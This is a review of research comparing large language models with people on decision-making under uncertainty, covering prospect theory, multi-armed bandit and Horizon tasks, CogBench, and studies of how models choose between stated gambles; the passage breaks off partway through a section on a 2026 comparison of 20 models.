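# How language models and people compare in decision-making under uncertainty

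## How people decide under uncertainty and how a language model is given the same tests

Decision-making under uncertainty means choosing among options, such as bets or medical treatments, without knowing their outcomes for sure. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades with small controlled games, which have revealed several regular habits in how people choose. Since 2022, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting what comes next. The researchers compare behavioural signatures, which are measurable patterns in choices, such as repeating a choice after a win, that reveal how a decision-maker works.

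In some of these games, the player reads the odds before choosing. In others, the player has to learn the odds by trying the options, and earns rewards while doing so. The second kind therefore involves information acquisition, which means choosing what to observe, ask or test before committing to a decision.

### Gambles with stated odds

The usual benchmark for a gamble is its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome times its probability. Suppose a coin toss pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100, or $25, so a player who cared only about the long-run average would accept. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) reported an experiment with 25 graduate students, and the typical student would have refused this toss. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.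 Psychologists call this loss aversion.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first set out in 1979, describes the habit mathematically. It replaces each sum of money with a subjective value and each probability with a decision weight. In the 1992 version, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88, so a loss counts for 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The weight of a probability p is p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), where g is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. All these constants are medians across the students.

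For the coin toss, the $150 gain has a value of 82.2 and the $100 loss a value of −129.5. The chance of winning gets a weight of 0.42 and the chance of losing a weight of 0.45. The weighted total is 34.6 − 58.8, or about −24, so the theory predicts refusal. But it overstates the students' reluctance. With these constants, the prize would have to be about $274 for the bet to be acceptable, well above the $202 that the students asked for.

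The weights matter most for probabilities near 0 and 1. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13, and a 95% chance only about 0.79. In Tversky and Kahneman's data, a 5% chance of winning $100 was worth $14 to the median student, nearly three times its expected value, while a 95% chance was worth $78. The median student also overweighted small chances of loss, treating a 5% risk of losing $100 as equivalent to a certain loss of $8. This overweighting of small probabilities helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

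These patterns have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original methods with 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the items. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 published estimates and found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955.

It is less clear how many people the coefficient describes. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured loss aversion in representative samples of the US population, totaling 3,000 people, and found that around half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70 to 90% of participants were loss averse. Loss aversion was also more common among people with high cognitive ability. A language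 model with a coefficient near 2 may therefore resemble university students more than the general public.

People's choices also depend on how they learn the odds. When a written description offers a 10% chance of £10 or a certain £1, most people take the gamble. When they learn the same odds by drawing outcomes one at a time, most prefer the certain £1, according to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*. The review *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports an average difference of 18.7 percentage points between choices made in these two ways when one option is risky and the other safe. An experimenter can give a language model either a sentence stating the odds or a list of past draws, and should compare its answers with those of people tested on the corresponding version.

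### Learning from outcomes

The standard test of learning by trial and error is the multi-armed bandit, a game named after the slot machine. The player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Researchers score the game by regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. In the restless version, the payoffs drift during the game, so an option that was poor fifty rounds ago may now be the best.

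A player who always picks the machine that currently looks best can stay with the wrong one for a long time. Exploring helps avoid this, and it can be directed or random. Directed exploration means choosing an option because little is known about it. Random exploration means trying other options because of noise in the player's choices, regardless of what is known about them. People do both. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that in the Horizon task, a two-machine game of varying length, people pick the less familiar machine more often and choose less predictably when they have six choices left than when they have one.

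People also tend to repeat their choices. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) had 258 online participants draw from two decks of cards whose share of winning cards kept changing. Participants stayed with the same deck 93.3% of the time after a win and switched only 39.2% of the time after a loss. Nobody always stayed after a win and always switched after a loss. Some of this repetition is sensible, because a deck that has been good is probably still good. Repeating the previous choice regardless of what the outcomes suggest is called perseveration.

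### A rule that separates the habits

A person who returns to the same machine may think it the best, may dislike the unknown or may simply be repeating. To tell these motives apart, researchers fit an equation to the whole sequence of choices. The one that recurs in work on language models makes the probability of choosing option k proportional to

exp{b[Q(k) + f S(k) + r repeat(k)]}

Q is the estimated value of the option, and S is the uncertainty about that value. The term repeat(k) is 1 for the option chosen last time and 0 for the others. The other three letters, b, f and r, describe the player. The sharpness b sets how closely choices follow the total in the square brackets, so a low b means a lot of random exploration. The uncertainty bonus f measures directed exploration, and the repetition bonus r measures perseveration. Dividing each option's term by the sum over all options makes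 the probabilities add up to 1.

Q and S come from a learning model that updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. After each reward, Q moves towards that reward by a fraction of the gap between them. The fraction is S² / (S² + the variance of the rewards), which is large while the option is unfamiliar and shrinks with experience. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-machine game to test both people and language models. In this game, each machine's S starts at 10 points, then falls to 3.0 after one try and 1.8 after three.

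For example, a player of that game might have tried machine A three times, most recently in the last round, and machine B once. The estimated values are 10 points for A and 9 for B. Zhang and colleagues estimated average values of 0.436 for b, 1.075 for f and 1.076 for r across the 45 people in their data. Those averages give the following probabilities.

| Terms in the rule | Total for A | Total for B | Chance of choosing B |
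|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | 10.0 | 9.0 | 39% |
| Value and uncertainty bonus | 11.9 | 12.2 | 53% |
| Value, uncertainty bonus and repetition bonus | 13.0 | 12.2 | 42% |

The uncertainty bonus makes the less familiar machine the more likely choice, even though it looks worse. The repetition bonus then cancels most of this effect, so the player chooses almost like someone with neither bonus. A researcher who leaves r out of the equation can therefore miss directed exploration.

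Leaving out the repetition bonus has lowered estimates of the uncertainty bonus in human data. Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, added the repetition bonus to an older rule that had only b and f. They tested eight combinations of learning and choice rules on 31 men playing a restless game with four options, and the version with both bonuses predicted the choices best. When Zhang and colleagues refitted choices from that experiment, the uncertainty bonus was 0.16 without the repetition term and 0.88 with it. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, fitted a rule without the term to a similar game and got a negative uncertainty bonus, −0.41 in one session and −0.47 in another. People who repeat choices out of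 habit keep returning to familiar options, so fitting a rule without a repetition term makes them look averse to uncertainty. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* suggests that people may do both in parallel, sticking with familiar options on some choices and seeking information on others.

The rule assumes that people weigh the options against each other, but Zid and colleagues found little sign of this. Only 3 of their 258 participants clearly took the value of both decks into account. A simpler account, in which people stay with an option until its value drops below some threshold and then leave, fitted the choices better. The equation is best treated as a way to measure people and language models on one scale, and how people actually make these choices remains an open question.

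### From the laboratory to a prompt

A bandit game is easy to turn into text. Zhang and colleagues first told the model that it was a real human playing slot machines and that its aim was to collect as much reward as possible. Before each choice, their program sent the model a list of all earlier rounds, with the machine chosen and the points received, and a request for the next choice. In one version of the prompt they required the model to answer with only a number, and in another they invited it to "think out loud" first. The program then read the answer, looked up the reward and added the round to the list, repeating this for 300 rounds in the longest game.

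The language model gets the same information as people in the human experiment, but under different conditions. Chakroun and colleagues' participants lay in a brain scanner, had 1.5 seconds to pick one of four coloured squares and had to remember the earlier payoffs, whereas a language model rereads the full record every time. This difference in memory demands may matter a good deal, since Witte and colleagues found that people's exploration scores were highly correlated with their working memory. The lack of real money is probably a smaller problem, at least for stated gambles. Tversky and Kahneman paid participants a flat fee and saw little difference between their findings and those of studies that paid according to results.

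A model that has been told it is human may choose as it would anyway, or it may imitate a person, and researchers cannot tell which from its answers alone.

Chance also enters a model's choices differently from a person's, because experimenters can set the model's temperature, which controls how random the selection of each word is. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran seven text-based psychology experiments on 35 language models at temperature zero, so the same prompt produced the same answer. At that setting, a low b means that value, uncertainty and repetition leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained, since it cannot come from random sampling. Zhang and colleagues tried low, default and high temperatures on their simpler models and saw no systematic change in the fitted numbers.

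Researchers give these tests to base models, assistants and reasoning models. A base model has only been trained to predict text, so the experimenter typically writes a transcript that stops where the choice belongs and lets the model complete it. Further training, called post-training, turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, both of which can follow instructions and answer questions. A reasoning model is also trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Experimenters can set the amount of reasoning in some of these models, and Zhang and colleagues used that setting to compare the same model at different amounts of reasoning.

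Post-training can change a model's behavior without changing its scores. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the base and chat forms of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. In one game, the player earns more with each pump of a balloon but loses everything if it bursts. The two forms scored the same, but their risk-taking was opposite. The score doesn't show this difference because a player who never pumps and one who never stops both earn nothing.

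### Three yardsticks

Behavioural alignment is the similarity between a model's behaviour and people's, as distinct from its compliance with human values or instructions. Researchers most often measure it by comparing the model with the average human result. Coda-Forno and colleagues rescaled every measure so that 0 stood for random play and 1 for the average participant. But an average can misrepresent individuals. If half the population is loss averse and half loss tolerant, the mean describes few people. Individual scores can be unreliable too. Witte and colleagues tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart, and the consistency of their exploration measures ranged from 0.11 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simple count of how often people switched machines was more consistent, at 0.56 to 0.69.

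Another standard for comparison is the optimal policy, the way of playing that earns the most on average. For a stated gamble played for money, that means choosing the option with the higher expected value. For a bandit with fixed payoffs, researchers have algorithms that are guaranteed to come close to the optimum over a long game. Those guarantees don't hold once the payoffs drift, and the "optimal" player in a published comparison is often a well-known algorithm that people can beat. In the restless four-machine game, Zhang and colleagues report average human regret of 1,509 points, against 2,308 for the upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value.

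The third measure is how well a model predicts each individual choice, scored by the probability it gave to the option the person chose. This is a stricter test than matching an average. Zid and colleagues' participants left a winning deck about 7% of the time, and a model that was certain they would stay would score very badly each time they left. A model can also predict people's choices well without playing well. The threshold rule best described those participants, but in simulations of the same games it picked the better deck 18 percentage points less often than the conventional rule that compares values.

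Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a model and people decide in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025. When the model was allowed to write out its reasoning, its average regret in the restless game was 1,504 points, almost the same as the human average of 1,509. But its fitted uncertainty bonus was −2.76, compared with 0.88 for people, and its repetition bonus was 0.73, compared with 5.45. It also chose the option with the best record so far 81% of the time, compared with 77% for people.

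The negative bonus does not prove that the model avoided uncertain options, because the same fit gave a bonus of −9.98 to the upper confidence bound algorithm, which has a built-in reward for uncertainty. The algorithm treats payoffs as fixed, so its uncertainty about a machine it has not chosen recently grows very slowly, while S in the equation grows faster because the payoffs drift. The fit does show that people and the model reached the same total through different sequences of choices.

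Players who explore differently can get similar scores for several reasons. A player loses points by checking machines that turn out to be poor, but also by staying with a machine that another has overtaken, so switching too often can lose as much as switching too rarely. In a short game, players may also have little to lose. Over ten rounds with two machines, people, language models and algorithms differed in regret by roughly one wrong choice, and directed exploration barely affects the score at that length. A single total also cannot separate sampling loss, the success lost by observing the wrong things, from inference loss, the success lost by misusing what was observed. A player who gathers poor evidence but uses it very well can therefore score the same as one who does the reverse.

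## The first tests, 2022 to 2024, and the missing directed exploration

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, a series of classic experiments as though it were a human participant. It earned more than people in a bandit game but played in an unusual way, with no sign of directed exploration. Over the next two years, other researchers changed the prompts, tested dozens of other models and designed harder games. All the models in this early work are now obsolete.

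### GPT-3 as a participant

Binz and Schulz began with twelve vignettes, short written problems that psychologists use to study judgement. In the best known, Linda is an outspoken and politically active woman, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But people tend to choose it, and GPT-3 did too. The model answered six of the twelve correctly, and its six errors were all common human errors.

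Some vignettes tested how the player gathers information. In one, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the player must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 could break the rule. Most people pick A and 4, but GPT-3 picked A and 7. In an earlier version of the paper, Binz and Schulz (2022) describe another problem, in which the player picks a medical test to tell two illnesses apart. People tend to pick the wrong test, probably because they overvalue one that is likely to come back positive if the diagnosis they favour is correct. GPT-3 made the same mistake.

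Small changes to the wording undid much of this. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. They told it that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, then asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, and it answered 20%. They changed a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, and GPT-3 still gave the usual wrong answer, $0.10 for the ball. A hurried reader might make the same mistake with the bat and ball, but someone who had understood the cab problem would be very unlikely to give a black cab a 20% chance.

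Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3 had seen the original vignettes in its training text, so they turned to new games that a program generated. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles with stated odds and payoffs, the largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. It showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had described, including the overweighting of small probabilities.

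Another game tested planning. The player picked a spaceship to one of two planets, but the ship reached the chosen planet only 70% of the time. When GPT-3 landed on the wrong planet and found treasure there, it became less likely to pick the same ship again, which is sensible because the other ship was more likely to return it to that planet. GPT-3 did badly on a test of cause and effect. It made the same predictions whether it was told that substance A produced substance B or the reverse.

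### How the Horizon task works

The bandit game in this series was the Horizon task, which Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) designed to tell directed exploration from random exploration in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*. Each game has two slot machines, and each machine's payoffs vary around an average that is fixed for that game but changes between games. The difference between the two averages can be small compared with the noise. *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* describes a version in which payoffs have a standard deviation of 8 points and the averages can be only 4 points apart. At that gap, one payoff from each machine would make the worse machine look better about 36% of the time.

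The experimenter dictates the first four choices. In the equal condition, the player tries each machine twice. In the unequal condition, the player tries one machine once and the other three times. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and knows the number in advance.

Researchers concentrate on the first free choice. In an ordinary bandit game, players keep returning to the machine that pays well, so they also learn the most about it. If they then try the other machine, they are choosing an option that is both less familiar and apparently worse, so their motive is unclear. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) explain in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* that the forced choices break this link between familiarity and payout, so that on the first free choice, the number of times a player has seen a machine is unrelated to how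 well it pays. The link quickly returns on later choices, as players favour the better machine.

In the unequal condition, directed exploration is measured by how often players choose the machine they have seen only once. In the equal condition, neither machine offers more information, so random exploration is measured by how often players choose the one with the lower average so far.

These frequencies have to be compared between short and long games, because some players dislike unfamiliar options and others choose carelessly however many choices remain. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out, a player with one choice left can't benefit from learning anything, so the short games provide a baseline. Exploration is the change from that baseline when six choices remain. By this measure, people use both directed and random exploration.

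A single choice reveals little. One of the prompts for GPT-3 listed a payoff of $51 from machine F and payoffs of $39, $40 and $26 from machine J. A player who wanted money would choose F, and so would a player who wanted information. Binz and Schulz therefore fitted an equation to the first free choices from many games. For the unequal condition, it sets the log-odds of choosing the less familiar machine, meaning the logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it, equal to

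w₁D + w₂h + w₃Dh + c

D is the average payoff of the less familiar machine minus that of the other. The term h is 1 in long games and 0 in short ones, and c is a constant. A positive w₂ indicates directed exploration, because the less familiar machine becomes more attractive in long games even when the payoffs are equal. In the equal condition, Binz and Schulz used the same equation to predict the choice between J and F. In that condition, a negative w₃ means that payoffs affect the choice less in long games, which is a sign of deliberate random exploration.

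### Good returns without directed exploration

Binz and Schulz ran 3,200 games with GPT-3, the same number that ten human participants would play. The model's average regret per choice was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. It matched people in the short games and did better at the start of the long ones, but people improved more as the long games went on and had caught up by the last choice. Exploring early lowered people's rewards, and six choices were too few to make up the loss.

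By this equation, GPT-3 did not explore the way people do. In the equal condition, it generally chose the better machine, with a w₁ of 0.18. Its w₃ was −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving aside the other terms, a machine that had paid $10 more on average would get about 86% of its choices in short games and 83% in long ones. In the unequal condition, w₂ was −0.15, so GPT-3 was no more likely to choose the less familiar machine in long games, when it had time to use what it learned.

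That estimate has a standard error of 0.27. If GPT-3 chose the less familiar machine half the time in short games with equal payoffs, the 95% range for long games would run from 34% to 59%, so this experiment alone can't rule out a modest amount of directed exploration.

Other results make it less likely. In the earlier version, Binz and Schulz noted that GPT-3 strongly preferred the machine it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. They suggested that its training was partly responsible, because a phrase that has just appeared several times in a text is likely to appear again. For the published version, they also tried twelve prompts with different currencies, machine names and cover stories. With eleven of them, GPT-3 had lower regret than people, but it did not choose more randomly in long games with any of the twelve. When the story was about investment funds instead of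 a casino and the options kept their original names, its preference for the familiar option was even stronger in the longer game.

Binz and Schulz thought GPT-3's lack of directed exploration made sense, because it learned by predicting text that others had written, while people learn by asking questions and acting on the world. This was a conjecture, since they had no model that had learned by acting to compare with GPT-3.

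### The effect of wording and temperature

Loya, Sinha and Futrell disputed the result in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023). They gave the Horizon task to three OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-3 that Binz and Schulz had used, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Higher temperatures led to worse early choices in long games, but regret then fell more steeply.

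The prompt mattered more than the temperature. Letting a model reason step by step before choosing lowered its regret. Another prompt had the model complete the sentence "Thinking step by step I choose Machine", which mentioned reasoning but left no room for it. This raised regret and also made GPT-3.5, a later model, behave most like people. When Loya and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to compare the machines' average payoffs and showed it how, it outperformed people. Telling it to choose the machine it had seen less often made it do worse than random play.

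Loya and colleagues concluded that simple changes to the prompt gave the models a human-like balance between exploring and using what they knew. Their evidence was that regret fell over the six free choices, as it does for people. But falling regret shows only that a player improves. A player who makes random mistakes at first and then settles on the better machine produces the same curve, and a high temperature adds random mistakes. To compare prompts, they used the temperature at which each model's regret had fallen most steeply, which favoured their conclusion. They did not report the test based on the first free choice, so their results did not overturn the earlier finding about directed exploration.

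They were right that a model's score can depend heavily on a single prompt. But their criticism that the earlier study used only one prompt per task doesn't apply to its published version, which includes the twelve variants.

### CogBench and its 35 models

GPT-3 might have been unusual among language models. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a much wider range of models with CogBench, which takes ten measures of behaviour from the tasks below and scores performance separately.

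| Task | What the player does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Estimates which of two urns a coloured ball came from | Weight given to the prior odds; weight given to the new evidence |
| Horizon task | Chooses between two machines after four forced choices | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Chooses between two machines that trade places as the better one, and rates its own confidence | How well confidence tracks accuracy |
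| Instrumental learning | Learns about four pairs of machines in the same session | Learning rate; extra learning from good surprises |
| Two-step task | Picks a spaceship, then an alien to trade with | Planning with a model of the game |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money sooner and more money later | Preference for immediate rewards |
| Balloon task | Pumps up a balloon that may burst | Risk-taking |

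Other models showed the same pattern as GPT-3 in the Horizon task. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked closely at seven well-known models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all but Google's PaLM 2 earned more than people. They did so mainly by choosing the machine that looked best, and they rarely explored the way people do. The exception was the chat version of Llama 2, which explored at random more than people did.

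The models also differed from people in the urn task, which tests how a player combines evidence already seen. People gave roughly equal weight to the prior odds and the colour of the ball, and too little to both. The models relied much more on the prior odds. Asking five of the models to break the problem into steps made their answers about 9% more accurate.

Larger models tended to perform better across the tasks and to plan more in the spaceship game. Neither the amount of training data nor training on computer code made a clear difference. But Coda-Forno and colleagues had to rely on the best available information about the size of some commercial models. The sample also had limited variety, since 24 of the 35 models were versions of Llama 2, though the regressions accounted for similarities between models from the same family.

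Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared models with and without training on human feedback, a kind of post-training that uses people's ratings of answers to improve a model. Models with this training were on average 11.7% closer to people across the ten measures. The researchers also describe them as about twice as close, but that figure comes from a two-dimensional map that they say is mainly for visualisation. The 11.7% is a simple difference between the two groups, and the group with human feedback included GPT-4 and other large commercial models, so size may explain some of it. Later work on predicting individual choices seems to have found the opposite effect of post-training.

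### A longer and harder bandit

A player who never explores can do well in the Horizon task because the games are so short. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) wanted a game in which such a player would fail. Their main test had five buttons and usually lasted 100 rounds. Each press earned either 1 point or nothing, and the chance of earning the point was 60% for the best button and 40% for each of the others.

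The researchers compared the models with three algorithms, which were upper confidence bound, Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm. Thompson sampling uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, which is the probability of each possible payoff rate given the results so far. Before each press, it draws one rate for each button from the posterior and chooses the button with the highest draw. The greedy algorithm tries every button once, then always presses the one with the highest average payoff so far.

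The greedy method shows how a player can get stuck. The best button pays nothing on its first try 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four pays on its first try 87% of the time. In the roughly 35% of games where both happen, the greedy player never returns to the best button, because that button's average stays at zero while another's stays above it. Playing longer doesn't help, because the player gathers no more evidence about the best button. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. They also found the opposite problem, uniform-like failure, in which the player keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often and never settles on the best one.

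They designed 32 prompts by combining five choices:

- whether the story was about pressing buttons or showing advertisements
- whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore
- whether the model saw every past round or a summary for each button
- whether it reasoned before answering
- whether it named one button or gave a probability for each

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, but used only some of the prompts on GPT-4 because of the cost. Some results from 100-round games are below. Rewards are medians, scaled so that the expected score is 1 for always pressing the best button and 0 for never pressing it.

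| Player | Games with no press of the best button in the last 50 rounds | Use of the least-pressed button (1 = equal use of all) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Upper confidence bound | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, with hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

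The highest reward in this table came from GPT-4 with the basic prompt, even though it abandoned the best button in half of those games. In many of the other games, it settled on the best button early and kept pressing it. A hundred rounds were too few for the problem to show in the reward, and each GPT-4 row covers only ten games. When games ran for 500 rounds, more than 60% of those with the basic prompt ended in suffix failure, and GPT-4 fell well behind the two exploring algorithms.

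Only GPT-4 with the last prompt in the table avoided both kinds of failure. It received the number of presses and the average reward for each button, was told to balance exploring with using what it knew, and reasoned before each choice. Its play looked most like Thompson sampling. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 throughout, and Llama 2 did worse still.

The summary may have helped because it did part of the inference for the model. If so, some of the failures came from difficulty reading a long record, and GPT-4's tendency to explore was stronger than they suggest. The direct evidence is weak, though. Over 200 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in about one of 40 games with the summary and five of 40 with the full record, a difference that chance could easily produce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also discuss experiments by Park and colleagues on the same five-button game, in which GPT-4 and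 its successor GPT-4o did well when the prompt gave reweighted losses but had difficulty without the reweighting. This makes the explanation more plausible.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that most combinations of model and prompt explored worse than standard algorithms. They had no human participants, so their study can't show whether people would fail in the same way, for example by getting stuck on a poor button. Its measures of failure also don't separate directed from random exploration. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human players at about the same time, and GPT-4 quickly found the best option. But their game had only two options with very different payoffs, so a player could do well with hardly any exploration. Both studies came before researchers tested reasoning models on bandit games in 2025.

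### Had the models read about the experiments?

The Linda problem and the card task are famous, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably read both the questions and discussions of people's mistakes. Its human-like answers might therefore repeat what people had written rather than come from human-like thinking. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) raised this objection in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*, a reply to Binz and Schulz, who had already acknowledged it. The objection is serious for the vignettes, because GPT-3 answered the altered versions as one would expect from a model that recognised the problem without understanding it.

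Binz and Schulz replied that their games can't have been in the training data, because a program generated the numbers. GPT-3 also couldn't have beaten chance in the Horizon task without using the payoffs in the prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues made a similar case for CogBench, although its questions about choosing between money now and money later are a fixed set.

New numbers prevent a model from reproducing a memorized answer, but its training data may still have included descriptions of the type of game. Descriptions of the Horizon task and of how people play it have been in print since 2014. Krishnamurthy and colleagues included the story about advertisements partly because companies use bandit algorithms to recommend content, and they hoped the story would lead a model to use what it had learned about those algorithms.

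This kind of knowledge can't easily explain the missing directed exploration, because a model that copied the published human results would explore more in the long games, and GPT-3 did not. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from human-like results much more than the evidence from the missing exploration.

Researchers could settle more of the question if they could search the training data. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), a review of research that uses language models to study cognition, lists hidden training data and closed models among the field's unsolved problems. Researchers can, however, change the story around a game without changing the game itself. When Binz and Schulz replaced the casino with investment funds, GPT-3 became more cautious, perhaps because people write about investments seriously. Although the payoffs in those games were new to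 the model, its choices still depended on the usual meanings of the words around them.

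## Choices between stated gambles, 2023 to 2026

When the prompt states the odds of a gamble, the player doesn't need to explore and can calculate which option has the higher expected value. GPT-3 did this less well than people and shared some of their biases. Later models' choices came closer to maximizing expected value, though some models changed much earlier than others, and the newest still show a few human tendencies.

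### From tempting mistakes to calculation

The first clear change appeared in puzzles rather than gambles. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tested OpenAI's models and 455 people on 150 new puzzles in the style of the bat-and-ball problem. One puzzle asks when a cave was half full if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills the cave in 60 days. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting.

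| Respondent | Correct answers | Tempting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

ChatGPT usually wrote out its working and GPT-3 did not, but this explains only part of the difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the GPT-4 version to answer without any working, it still got 88% right. When they told GPT-3 to use algebra, it gave the tempting wrong answer 29% of the time, but much of its algebra was wrong and it got 28% right. The researchers also suspected that ChatGPT's training data included many similar puzzles. Since the puzzles involve no chance, the results are only indirect evidence about gambles.

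In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo made consistent choices about risk. In each of 25 rounds, the player divided 100 points between two assets with different prices, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an even chance. The prices changed from round to round. The researchers then scored the player's choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all of them. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.998, compared with 0.980 for people.

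A player can score 1 for consistency without maximising expected value, for example by always being equally cautious. To maximise expected value, a player would put all 100 points on the cheaper asset. The preferences Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5 imply that it would put only about 67 points on an asset that cost half as much as the other.

The high score also depended on how the task was presented. Chen and colleagues first gave prices as the number of units that one point would buy. When they instead gave the number of points that one unit cost, the average score fell to 0.901 and GPT-3.5 hardly responded to prices. When they offered a list of 11 ready-made combinations, the score fell to 0.843. People's scores also fell, but by less. GPT-3.5 therefore had no stable attitude to risk across versions of the task.

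### What a model chooses and what it expects of people

A model could follow expected value itself and still predict correctly that people often don't. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 either to choose a gamble or to predict which one a person would choose. They used 9,831 gambles from a large collection of human choices.

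When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, and its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Following expected value is a reasonable way to choose, but GPT-4o overestimated how closely people do so.

The predictions still had a correlation of 0.61 with the human choices, while a rule that always predicted the higher expected value would have had a correlation of 0.48. Oddly, GPT-4o's answers came closer to what people choose when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

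People also tend to overestimate how rational others are. In another test, GPT-4o and people inferred what someone liked from that person's choices, and their inferences had a correlation of 0.97. A model that expects too much rationality may therefore seem quite human to its users.

The model stood in for a human participant when it chose between gambles in this study, so some of its choices may also have been predictions about people. Without reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value fell from 0.94 to 0.28, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the stated probabilities on some questions.

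Some models of the same generation became more human-like as they improved. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used classic psychology questions, including a pair by Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, the player has been given $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the player has been given $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same, but most people take the sure option in the first question and gamble in the second.

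Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to use new evidence, newer models' answers tended to be less like people's and more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the answers about preferences more human. But six questions are very few, and the models' training data may have included discussions of these famous questions, so the thousands of less familiar gambles in Liu and colleagues' study deserve more weight.

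### Twenty models and 360 people

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, most from 2025, with 360 people in the United States. It used three pairs of gambles that resembled well-known ones without copying them.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 and 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
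| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

Each pair also appeared as losses, which switches which option is better. The researchers changed the order of the options and sometimes asked for an explanation. They asked each model each question ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They compared these frequencies with people's and with the choices of a hypothetical player who always maximises expected value.

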